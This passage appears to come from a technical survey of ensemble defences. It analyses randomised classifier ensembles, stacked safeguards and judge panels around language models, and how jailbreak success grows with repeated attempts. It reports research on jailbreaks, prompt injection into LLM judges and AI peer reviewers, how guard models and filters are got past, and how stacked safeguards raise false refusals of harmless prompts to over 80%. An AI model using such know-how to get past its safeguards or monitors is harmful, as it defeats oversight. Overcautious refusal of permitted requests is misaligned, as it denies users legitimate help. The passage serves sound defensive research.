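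Running the older attack with ten random restarts made it slightly weaker, raising the ensemble's accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%, even though extra attempts should not help the defender. The restarts found perturbations with a higher average error, but these fooled the networks less often, which suggests the attack was maximising the wrong quantity.

### The replacement

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own method, BARRE, also trains networks one after another, but it attacks the whole random ensemble during training, including the network being trained. The new network therefore learns to resist attacks on itself as well as on the others, and its risk stays close to theirs. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an improved version of ARC, at a budget of 8/255. The ensembles have five networks for the first two network types and four for ResNet-18.

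| Network type | One network | Random draw, trained independently | Random draw, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

BARRE gains 3 to 5 points over a single network. A much simpler method, training several networks adversarially from different starting weights and drawing one at random, achieves most of that gain. With four networks, BARRE is nearly as robust as averaged MRBoost ensembles and uses a quarter of the computation per image. A random draw from five ResNet-20 networks is slightly more robust than one MobileNetV1, which needs almost four times as many operations. But the defender still has to train and store all the networks.

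The published accuracies also show how much transfer remains. Putting the results for BARRE ensembles of two networks into the theorem's formula gives a p of about 0.06 for all three network types. On only about 6% of images could the attacker fool either network but not both at once, although each network was vulnerable on more than half. For the five ResNet-20 networks, the theoretical limit would allow a robust accuracy of 87%, compared with the 47% that BARRE achieved. (The limit is out of reach here in any case, since the ensemble got only 76% of images right without an attack.)

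BARRE's figures come from 20-step attacks, and the improved ARC lowered them by up to 1.5 points compared with the original. A stronger attack could lower them further, which could remove much of a gain of only 3 to 5 points.

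## Do stacked safeguards and panels of judges around language models fail together?

Companies that run chatbots usually add a stack of safeguards in case the language model fails to refuse a harmful request. An input filter checks each prompt, for example for improbable strings of characters, before the model reads it. A guard model, which is a second language model trained to recognise harmful text, classifies the prompt, the answer or both. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes the prompt, and an output check inspects the answer before the user gets it. Any one of these safeguards can block the exchange. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) counts a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past the guardrail and the model still produces something harmful.

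Developers use language models to grade essays, compare chatbot answers and review papers. A panel gives the same text to several models and usually takes the majority verdict or the median score, so an attacker who hides an instruction in the text has to sway about half the panel. Some panels are stricter, such as the one in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which accepts a piece of database code only if every judge approves it. An attacker who wants bad code accepted must then fool every judge, just as they would have to get past every safeguard in a stack.

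In both systems one text reaches every member, so their protection depends on how often the members fail on the same text.

### Two safeguards and one prompt

If two safeguards see the same prompt, the chance that both let it through is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacked prompts that each safeguard lets through, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each lets through 20%. If their failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, the second term adds 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096, and both fail 13.6% of the time. The second safeguard still cuts the failure rate from 20% to 13.6%, but a designer who multiplied the two rates would expect 4%, less than a third of the actual rate.

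Figures in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) show the size of this error. Maloyan and Namiot put three filters in front of language-model judges: one measures how predictable the text is, one looks for suspicious phrases, and one is a trained classifier. Against an adaptive attack, the filters missed 58%, 64% and 68% of the attacked texts. If they failed independently, about 25% of the texts would get past all three, but 42% did. Against the simplest attack, the same calculation gives 6%, and the measured figure was 19%.

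### Seven safeguards

Guides to securing language models often recommend stacking safeguards, on the grounds that different ones probably make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), found that nobody had measured this for any pair of safeguards, and set out to do so. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. The attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

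Two of the safeguards, a likelihood filter and a check for anomalous tokens, examine the wording of the prompt. Two others are probes, one reading an early layer of the model and the other a middle layer. The remaining three are an eight-billion-parameter guard model, a fixed system prompt that makes refusal more likely, and the vote over altered copies described in an earlier section, here using four copies. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the adjustable thresholds to block about 1% of ordinary instructions.

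The attacks came from two families, both adapted to the safeguard in place. One was a genetic search, which evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. The other used a second language model and evaluated only 24. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna over three runs and the share of 100 harmless prompts that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Language-model attack | Harmless prompts refused |
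|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model provides nearly all the protection against the genetic search. The vote helps a little, and the other five safeguards make no measurable difference. Against the language-model attack, the guard model lets through 19%, six times as much as against the genetic search, even though the language-model attack had a thirtieth of the budget. The guard model apparently flagged the genetic search's prompts as jailbreak attempts but classified many of the language-model attack's prompts as harmless.

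With the guard model in place, 81% of the language-model attack's attempts failed, compared with 78% with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% as evidence that the guard is still useful. The best protection against that attack was the refusal-priming prompt. It had done nothing against the genetic search, so someone who tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard model and discarded the prompt.

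### Do they fail on the same requests?

One way to measure shared weakness is to attack each safeguard separately, record which of the 100 requests get through, and correlate the results. Under the genetic search, the fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, which looks like a serious shared weakness.

As a baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against the model with no safeguards. The lists of successful requests from any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. The most correlated pair of safeguards exceeded this by only 0.026, a small difference given that the three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. So the experiment gives no sign that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond what the attack produces by itself.

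The safeguards don't fail independently, mostly because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguards surround the model. Adjusting for these differences between requests removes 71% of the average correlation between pairs of safeguards.

Pairs that include the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values don't show that the guard complements the other safeguards. The guard fails 3% of the time and the likelihood filter 72%. With failure rates that far apart, the correlation can't exceed about 0.11, even if every request that gets past the guard also gets past the filter. The measured correlation for that pair was 0.11, which is about the maximum.

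### Do they fail on the same prompts?

The formula above applies to a single prompt, but a request that gets past two safeguards may need a different prompt for each. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore tested all 800 final prompts from one full set of genetic searches against every safeguard.

The failures of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the model's own answer every time. The token-anomaly check blocked 7 prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. Four of the seven safeguards therefore blocked few or no prompts under attack, while the guard model blocked 786.

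Two safeguards that never react will seem to share a weakness, however different their mechanisms are, which can mislead anyone measuring diversity. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the undefended model when comparing safeguards. If a safeguard's failures match the undefended model's almost exactly, the safeguard is contributing nothing, and its correlation with other safeguards is little evidence of how they work.

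### Attacking the whole stack

A company needs to know how often an attack aimed at the entire stack succeeds. The next table compares that rate with a prediction from the separate tests, which is the share of requests that beat every member when the attack targeted each one alone. All figures are for the genetic search on Vicuna.

| Stack | Predicted | Best member alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
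| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Anomaly check and vote | 59% | 65% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards did, by about seven points. (Multiplying the six separate rates would have predicted 14%. Each of those rates already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times.)

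The prediction was too optimistic for all five stacks without the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed put this down to interactions between the safeguards, but the gap for the pairs may have a simpler cause. The genetic search is random, and it succeeds on somewhat different requests each time. Two runs against the bare model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula both succeed on

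0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

That is the prediction for the two probes with no safeguards involved. Requiring separate runs to succeed on the same request counts chance failures against the attacker, while an attacker who faces the whole stack needs only one successful run. Interactions could still matter, especially with six members, but these figures don't establish that they do.

### The price of a veto

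Stacking safeguards also increases false refusals. Of the 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. If the refusals had been independent, the number would have been 81. Here the overlap between safeguards helps, because it reduces the number of harmless prompts refused.

The assembled stack refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. An interaction between safeguards is the only plausible explanation here, because nobody was searching for difficult prompts. The priming prompt and the vote both change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither had caused alone. On 400 prompts from a benchmark for excessive refusal, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, but the stack refused 398 (99.5%).

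The full stack would be hard to justify over the guard model alone. It lowered the genetic search's success from 3% to 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. The false refusals were also hard to predict from results on ordinary instructions. The middle-layer probe was set to block about 1% of those, but it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which cover similar subjects to the harmful ones.

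*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) found that combining several defences that push a model towards refusal made it safer but less likely to answer. Some mixtures of different kinds of defence kept a better balance between safety and willingness to answer.

### What two old models can show

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose a weakly protected model because correlation is undefined for a safeguard that never fails. Their method therefore works best on stacks that are too weak to rely on.

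Against Llama 2, the genetic search succeeded on only 15% of requests with no safeguards, and on none of 300 attempts with the full stack. But the bare model refused half of the harmless prompts, and the full stack refused all of them. The baseline correlation between runs of the attack ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide to compare safeguards against. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 6% of attempts, slightly more than the 5% that the priming prompt let through on its own.

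The vote over altered copies may even have made attacks more likely to succeed. The genetic search succeeded 50% of the time against the vote and 15% against the bare model, mostly because the search against the vote happened to find stronger prompts. On identical prompts, the rates were 53% with the vote and 42% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. The vote could plausibly help attacks, though, because it returns a harmful answer whenever most copies get one.

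The experiment also covers only single prompts and one benchmark, and its automatic grader gave inconsistent results on 4.7% of repeated judgments. We can't infer from it how correlated the safeguards around today's leading models are. The guard model's reversal is probably the safest result to generalize, because one example is enough to show that a safeguard's measured strength depends on the attack.

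### One judge under injection

Whether panels help depends on how badly single judges do. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that score one text, compare two, or rank several. The format affects what an attack can achieve and what "success" means in a published figure.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks meant to raise judges' ratings of deliberately bad answers. On translations, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge scored one answer and 51.1% of the time when it compared the bad answer with a good one. These rates aren't directly comparable because the two tests define success differently. In the scoring test, an attack succeeds if it raises the score by any amount more than the text's real improvement justifies. In the comparison test, every failure to pick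 the good answer counts, including mistakes the judge would have made without an attack, so a judge that chose at random would give the attack a 50% success rate.

Li and colleagues also report that attacks succeed less often as the number of candidate answers rises from two to ten. They call this an "n-judge" result in one place, but the test uses one judge choosing among more answers, not a panel. With ten answers, a random choice would pick the attacked one only 10% of the time.

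Defences for a single judge, like stacked safeguards, also make the system work less well for honest users. The defence that reduced attacks most, which splits the text into different tokens, cut the attack success rate from about 60% to 17% but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal scoring behaviour.

Newer judges can be much better at resisting injected instructions. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), larger judges often became more accurate when the answers contained such instructions. Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with one type of injection, apparently because it treated the injected text as evidence against the answer. Small judges remained highly vulnerable. A panel of small models may therefore be a worse choice than one good judge, so it matters which single judge a panel is compared with.

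### What the committee figures measure

Maloyan and Namiot also tested committees of judges under attack, and Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, discusses the results more fully. An attack counts as successful if it moves the score by at least two points or changes the verdict. The committees use the majority verdict or the median score, and need at least 60% agreement to decide. These are the success rates of the adaptive attack:

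| Judge or committee | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42.9% |
| Committee of three | 39.4% |
| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

Maloyan reports that the larger committees reduce attack success by 47 to 55 percentage points, measured against Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge. Compared with Claude 3 Opus alone, the reduction is 3.5 points with three models, 16 with five and 24 with seven. A 24-point reduction would still be a large improvement if it held up.

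It is hard to see how a vote produced this result. The attack fools the five listed judges 59% of the time on average, so if their errors were independent, it would fool a majority of them even more often, 66% of the time. Maloyan acknowledges that only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus meet the condition of Condorcet's theorem, and suggests that differences between the models explain the result.

Differences can't plausibly explain it all. The five success rates add up to 2.93, so the attack fools 2.93 judges on average. If it fooled a majority only 26.8% of the time, the average could be at most

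0.268 × 5 + 0.732 × 2 = 2.80

and that would require it to fool all five judges or exactly two, every time. Sampling error might close the gap between 2.80 and 2.93, but no real panel is likely to behave in that way.

More likely, the committee faced a weaker attack than the single judges did. An attack adapted to one judge only partly transfers to others. Maloyan and Namiot measured transfer of 58% between the open-weight judges and 32% between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. If the attacker optimised against one member before the committee voted, the 19.3% is for an attack that wasn't adapted to most of the panel. Some attacks could also have succeeded without showing up in the median, since three judges can each move by two points without moving the median that far. The paper names only five judge models, so it is unclear which seven made up the committee.

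Maloyan's table lists attack success rates of 42.1% for the three filters combined and 19.3% for the committee of seven. In the earlier paper, however, the 42.1% is the share of attacks that the filters failed to detect. Some of those attacks would not have changed the judge's score, so the table doesn't establish that committees resist attacks better than filters.

If the five judges erred independently at the rates in the table, requiring all of them to approve would cut the attack's success rate to 6%. The reduction would be smaller if the judges tended to be fooled together, and honest work would also need all five approvals.

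### How many votes does a panel have?

Several studies from 2026 measured how much judges' errors overlap when nobody is attacking. They use a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ̄)

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges is worth more than 2.6.

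All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli's more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

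Mixing model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the 21 combinations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even with few effective votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges amounted to 3.5 effective votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

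Ordinary mistakes are only a rough guide to how judges fail under attack. An attacker looks for texts that make the judges fail together, so the correlation under a well-aimed attack could be higher than any of these. *RoPoLL* (2026) proposes rules for combining judgments that tolerate corrupted judges, with a guarantee that holds while fewer than half the panel is corrupted. Once half or more are corrupted, they can imitate any result, as captured sensors can. Correlation weakens the guarantee, because adding judges no longer makes it extremely unlikely that most of them fail by chance. One injected text reaches every judge and could corrupt most of them at once.

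Automated peer review is a practical test of whether AI judges fail together. *SafeReview* (2026) found that hidden text in a paper raised AI reviewers' average rating from 5.72 to 7.33, and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's rating by 4.26 points. Its own system combines scores from four reviewers, on the reasoning that hidden text must then sway several of them. How many it must sway depends on how the scores are combined. If the system averages them, raising one reviewer's score by 4.26 points lifts the result by more than a point, while a median would move much less or not at all.

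A panel can also keep the attacker's text away from one of its members. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several review systems on papers with injected text, and one called AI Reviewer was only mildly affected on one of the two measures, possibly because its final "meta-reviewer" never receives the injected instruction. AI Reviewer's review form also has a limitations section that the injected text didn't target, which could also explain the result, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

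## How fast does attack success grow with repeated attempts?

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while the defender has to stop every attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With a 1% chance per attempt, ten attempts succeed about 10% of the time, a hundred 63% of the time, and a thousand practically always. To hold an attacker with a thousand attempts to a 1% chance overall, the defender has to bring the chance per attempt down to about 1 in 100,000. The attempts don't have to come from one person. A thousand people who each try once give the defender the same problem. (All of this assumes that nobody notices the run of failures and blocks the attacker, a possibility that the next section covers.)

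The formula depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, submitting that image a hundred times is no better than submitting it once. Repetition can help only if the input or the system changes between attempts.

### Resubmitting the same image

The Nag Factor lets an attacker beat randomized smoothing by resubmitting the same image until fresh noise produces a wrong answer. If the system labels the image correctly with probability p each time, the attacker succeeds within N tries with probability 1 − pᴺ. If the system reuses the same noise, it gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help.

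The two systems are equally accurate on average on the first submission, but after that only the one with fresh noise gets worse. Lucas and colleagues write this as an inequality for each image, but strictly it holds only on average. If p is 0.9, one fixed draw in ten misclassifies the image on every submission, while fresh noise would usually correct the mistake on the next one. That correction doesn't help the defender, because the attacker needed only one error. After ten submissions, the system with fresh noise has a 65% chance of having made at least one error, while the fixed one still has a 10% chance.

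Voting over more copies makes errors rarer but does not eliminate them. Suppose 60% of noisy copies of an image get the right label and the rest all get the same wrong one. A vote over 100 copies then fails to favour the right label about 2.7% of the time, so an attacker who submits the image 100 times has a 94% chance of getting past it at least once. If 70% of the copies get the right label, that chance falls to about 0.2%. The images at risk are therefore those where the vote is close, and an attacker can perturb an image to make the vote close.

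To measure the effect of repeated attempts on smoothing, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided the results into groups, treating each group as one attempt. They compared this with fixed-seed smoothing, which reuses the same noise by resetting the random number generator before every prediction. As the attacker made more attempts, the accuracy of fixed-seed smoothing stayed level, while the accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell below it. This happened at every group size they tried, including the usual 100 copies.

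To test whether fixing the noise weakens the defence, Lucas and colleagues attacked the fixed-noise and random-noise versions with projected gradient descent, the standard many-step white-box attack. The two versions were equally robust from about five noisy copies onwards. The researchers conclude that the robustness comes from aggregating the answers on many points around the image, which works just as well when the points never change.

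They repeated the comparison on two defences that add noise to an image and then clean it up. One of them, which uses an energy-based model, was nearly identical in both versions. The other, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, and its results were less tidy:

| Noise used by DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| the same noise every time | 67% |
| two noise patterns in turn | 83% |
| fresh noise every time | 88% |

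Cycling through only three noise patterns gave the same accuracy as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version keeps most of the robustness, but a loss of 21 points is large. Changing the noise may make the attacker's task harder, since the perturbation has to work on whichever pattern comes next. Or it may only disrupt an attack that follows a gradient, as in the cases of gradient masking described earlier. The accuracies are consistent with both explanations, and in either case a persistent attacker could recover some of the difference by resubmitting.

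Lucas and colleagues advise designers to avoid randomness where they can, partly because deterministic defences are easier to test. Using a fixed seed for a randomised defence doesn't stop an attacker who changes the image slightly each time. It also undermines the certificate for smoothing, because the certificate's statistics are valid only if the attacker couldn't see the noise before choosing the image.

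### A fresh draw between two models

The same argument applies to a defender who picks one of two models at random for each input. In the earlier example, a 50:50 draw lowered the risk from 50% to 46%. The attack always worked on 35% of the images, and on another 22% it worked on half the draws. If every attempt gets a fresh draw, the risk after N attempts is

0.35 + 0.22 · (1 − 0.5ᴺ)

| Attempts | Fresh draw each time | Better model every time |
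|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 50% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 50% |
| 10 | 57% | 50% |

The advantage is gone by the second attempt. With enough attempts, the attacker succeeds on every image where at least one model is vulnerable, so adding models to the draw gives a persistent attacker more chances.

Drawing once and keeping the chosen model secret doesn't help much either. An attacker who fails against one model can aim the next perturbation at the other, and after two attempts the expected risk is 51%, the average of the two models' risks. The theorem about random draws therefore applies when the attacker gets only one try, as at a border gate that detains anyone it rejects.

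### Ten thousand attempts on a language model

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At ordinary settings, a model may refuse a request and then answer the same request a minute later.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how attack success grows with repeated attempts. They submitted up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, using random surface changes that kept the meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 50% to 89% between 100 and 10,000 attempts. These models are now old, but researchers still study the shape of the curve relating success to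 the number of attempts.

After 500 attempts, changing the wording had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as plain repetition, depending on the model. At a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness, plain repetition gained almost nothing, just like resubmitting an image to a fixed-seed classifier. Luck still played a large part in the altered versions' success, since a version that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues resubmitted it.

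They found that success followed a simple curve over several orders of magnitude:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where ASR is the attack success rate, N the number of attempts, and a and b constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, in which multiplying N by ten always multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. A curve through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). The curve passes through 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88% at 100,000. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average.

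Attack success grows much more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula for independent attempts suggests. Attacks succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts, but more than a fifth of requests had still not yielded a success after 10,000. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the 41% figure would imply a chance of 0.53% per attempt, and attacks would succeed on 99.5% of requests within 1,000 attempts.

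### Where the power law comes from

This happens because requests differ greatly in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data one request at a time. The failure rate for each request fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, and the power law appeared only when the rates were averaged across requests.

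Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of requests, with chances per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

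Each group goes from mostly safe to mostly broken over a fairly narrow range of attempts. Because that range differs between groups, the average attack success rate rises slowly, by about 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts.

The general result takes only a few lines. Let f(p) describe how common each chance p is among the requests. The average failure rate after N attempts is

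F(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ f(p) dp

For large N, only requests with a very small p still contribute, and for these (1 − p)ᴺ is close to e^(−Np). Suppose that f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) near zero, where C is a constant. Substituting u = Np then gives

F(N) ≈ C ∫₀^∞ e^(−Np) p^(b−1) dp = C · N^(−b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du

The last integral no longer contains N, so F(N) is a constant times N^(−b). When failures are rare, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to F(N), which gives the fitted curve. The requests that still fail after N attempts are mostly those with a chance of success below 1/N per attempt, and their share shrinks as N^(−b).

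Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies that the chances pile up near zero in this way. This explains an exception in the original data, where success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

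### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Defenders can estimate each request's chance of success from a small test and use the formula to predict the success rate at a thousand attempts, but this method fails on hard requests. If the true chance is 0.2%, a test of 100 attempts will produce no successes 82% of the time. The estimate is then zero for any N, although a thousand real attempts would succeed at least once with probability 86%.

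Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting one distribution to all the requests together. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose parameter α sets how strongly they crowd towards zero. The prediction from a test of n attempts is then

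ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

The test covered three attacks, two models and two automatic graders. Using 100 attempts per request, the Beta model predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method. In one case, the true success rate was 92.6%, and the Beta model predicted 89.4% while the obvious method predicted 77.2%.

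A smaller α means slower growth. If half the requests survive 100 attempts, getting the survivors down to 5% takes 1,000 attempts when α is 1 and 10,000 when α is 0.5. (One passage in the paper has this backwards, but its formulas are right.)

Attacks differ in α, so their ranking can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack model called ADV-LLM outperformed random text changes on the first attempt. The random changes overtook it at 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A safety test that allows one attempt per request can therefore lead a defender to prepare for the wrong attack.

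### Is it really a power law?

Two papers from 2026 dispute the curve, for different reasons. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, accept it for weak attacks but find that failures can fall much faster under strong ones. Their formula for the failure rate is

C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

where ν plays the part of b, and μ is zero if some requests are almost perfectly safe. A strong attack may leave no such requests. If even the hardest request has a 1% chance per attempt, μ is about 0.01, and the exponential factor takes over after a few hundred attempts. In their experiments, attacked prompts bent the curve this way for Llama 3.2 3B, while the curve for a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

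*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed power law and that the exponential part may come from the size of the benchmark. In its model, the logarithm of each request's chance of success follows a bell curve, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs, so the exponent should keep rising with the number of attempts. On 400 requests, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Making ten times as many attempts removes about a fifth of the surviving requests at an exponent of 0.1 and 99% at an exponent of 2.

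The point about benchmark size is simple and, I think, hard to answer.

Any finite set of requests contains a hardest one, and once attacks have succeeded on the others, the average success rate follows that request's exponential curve. Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. The exponential part began later in larger subsets, as expected if the benchmark's size causes it. If every request really had a minimum chance of success, the exponential part would have begun at the same point regardless of subset size.

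This doesn't settle what happens in Halder and colleagues' experiments, because they used attacks that optimise a prompt, such as GCG, which Biroli's model explicitly excludes. But a stronger attack raises every request's chance of success, so the hardest request would take fewer attempts, which would also bend the curve on a benchmark of fixed size. Repeating Halder and colleagues' measurements on benchmarks of several sizes would show which explanation is right.

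The disagreement matters more for the theory than for the success rate. Biroli predicted the share of requests surviving 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. But on one of the two language models tested, the two predictions diverged only after fewer than one request in a thousand survived, when any defender would already consider the model broken. Biroli also used open-weight models of at most nine billion parameters, and mostly added noise to their internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its text.

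If the exponent does rise, forecasts from small tests will tend to be too low. Hughes and colleagues had already found in 2024 that their forecasts consistently underestimated attack success against the more vulnerable models.

In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) fit a third kind of curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. They plot success against the attacker's computation, which makes different kinds of attack comparable, so their curve doesn't directly contradict the others.

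### Grading a hundred replies

All of these curves depend on a grader, usually another model, that classifies each reply as harmful or harmless. With more attempts, both the grader and the model have more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will record a success on 63% of requests after 100 attempts, even if the model never complies.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged, 100 times each at a standard temperature. They counted an attack as successful if any of the 100 replies passed the grader. The single-reply column comes from their main benchmark.

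| Grader | One reply per request | 100 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with strict criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Reading by hand | no figure | about 42% |

The first grader counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and some of those replies were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. The strict grader checks whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The reading by hand was informal and relied on one author's judgement, but it largely agreed with the strict grader. Repetition therefore had a real effect. A model that had refused all 50 requests gave harmful answers to roughly 20 of them when asked often enough. The first grader counted more than twice that many successes.

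Biroli's results show how much the choice of grader can shift the whole curve. On the same replies, one grader flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. In a blind check, people agreed with 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. About 100 attempts were enough to break the hardest request for one small model by the first grader's count, while the fitted curve for the second grader put the number at about 20,000. People also judged 3% of the replies that both graders had passed to be harmful, so the graders miss harmful replies as well as flagging harmless ones.

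Checking flagged replies by hand removes false successes but can also miss real ones. Hughes and colleagues stopped their search at the first flagged reply for each request, then reviewed every flagged reply by hand. When they overturned a flag, they counted the request as a failure, although later attempts might have succeeded. They say this is why some of their curves flatten at high N.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving unmodified requests the same number of attempts as the attack. Otherwise, an attack that gets 25 tries may look clever when it was only persistent. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests beat one that uses fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%, with up to 25 replies against one. When both got at most five, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%. (The change also cut the number of separate searches it could run, so the number of replies may not explain all of the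 reversal.)

### Rates by number of attempts in system cards

Some laboratories now publish attack success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. The clearest figures concern prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan for a model released in November 2025. The last column is calculated as if attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success.

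| Attempts | Measured success against Opus 4.5 | Expected if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
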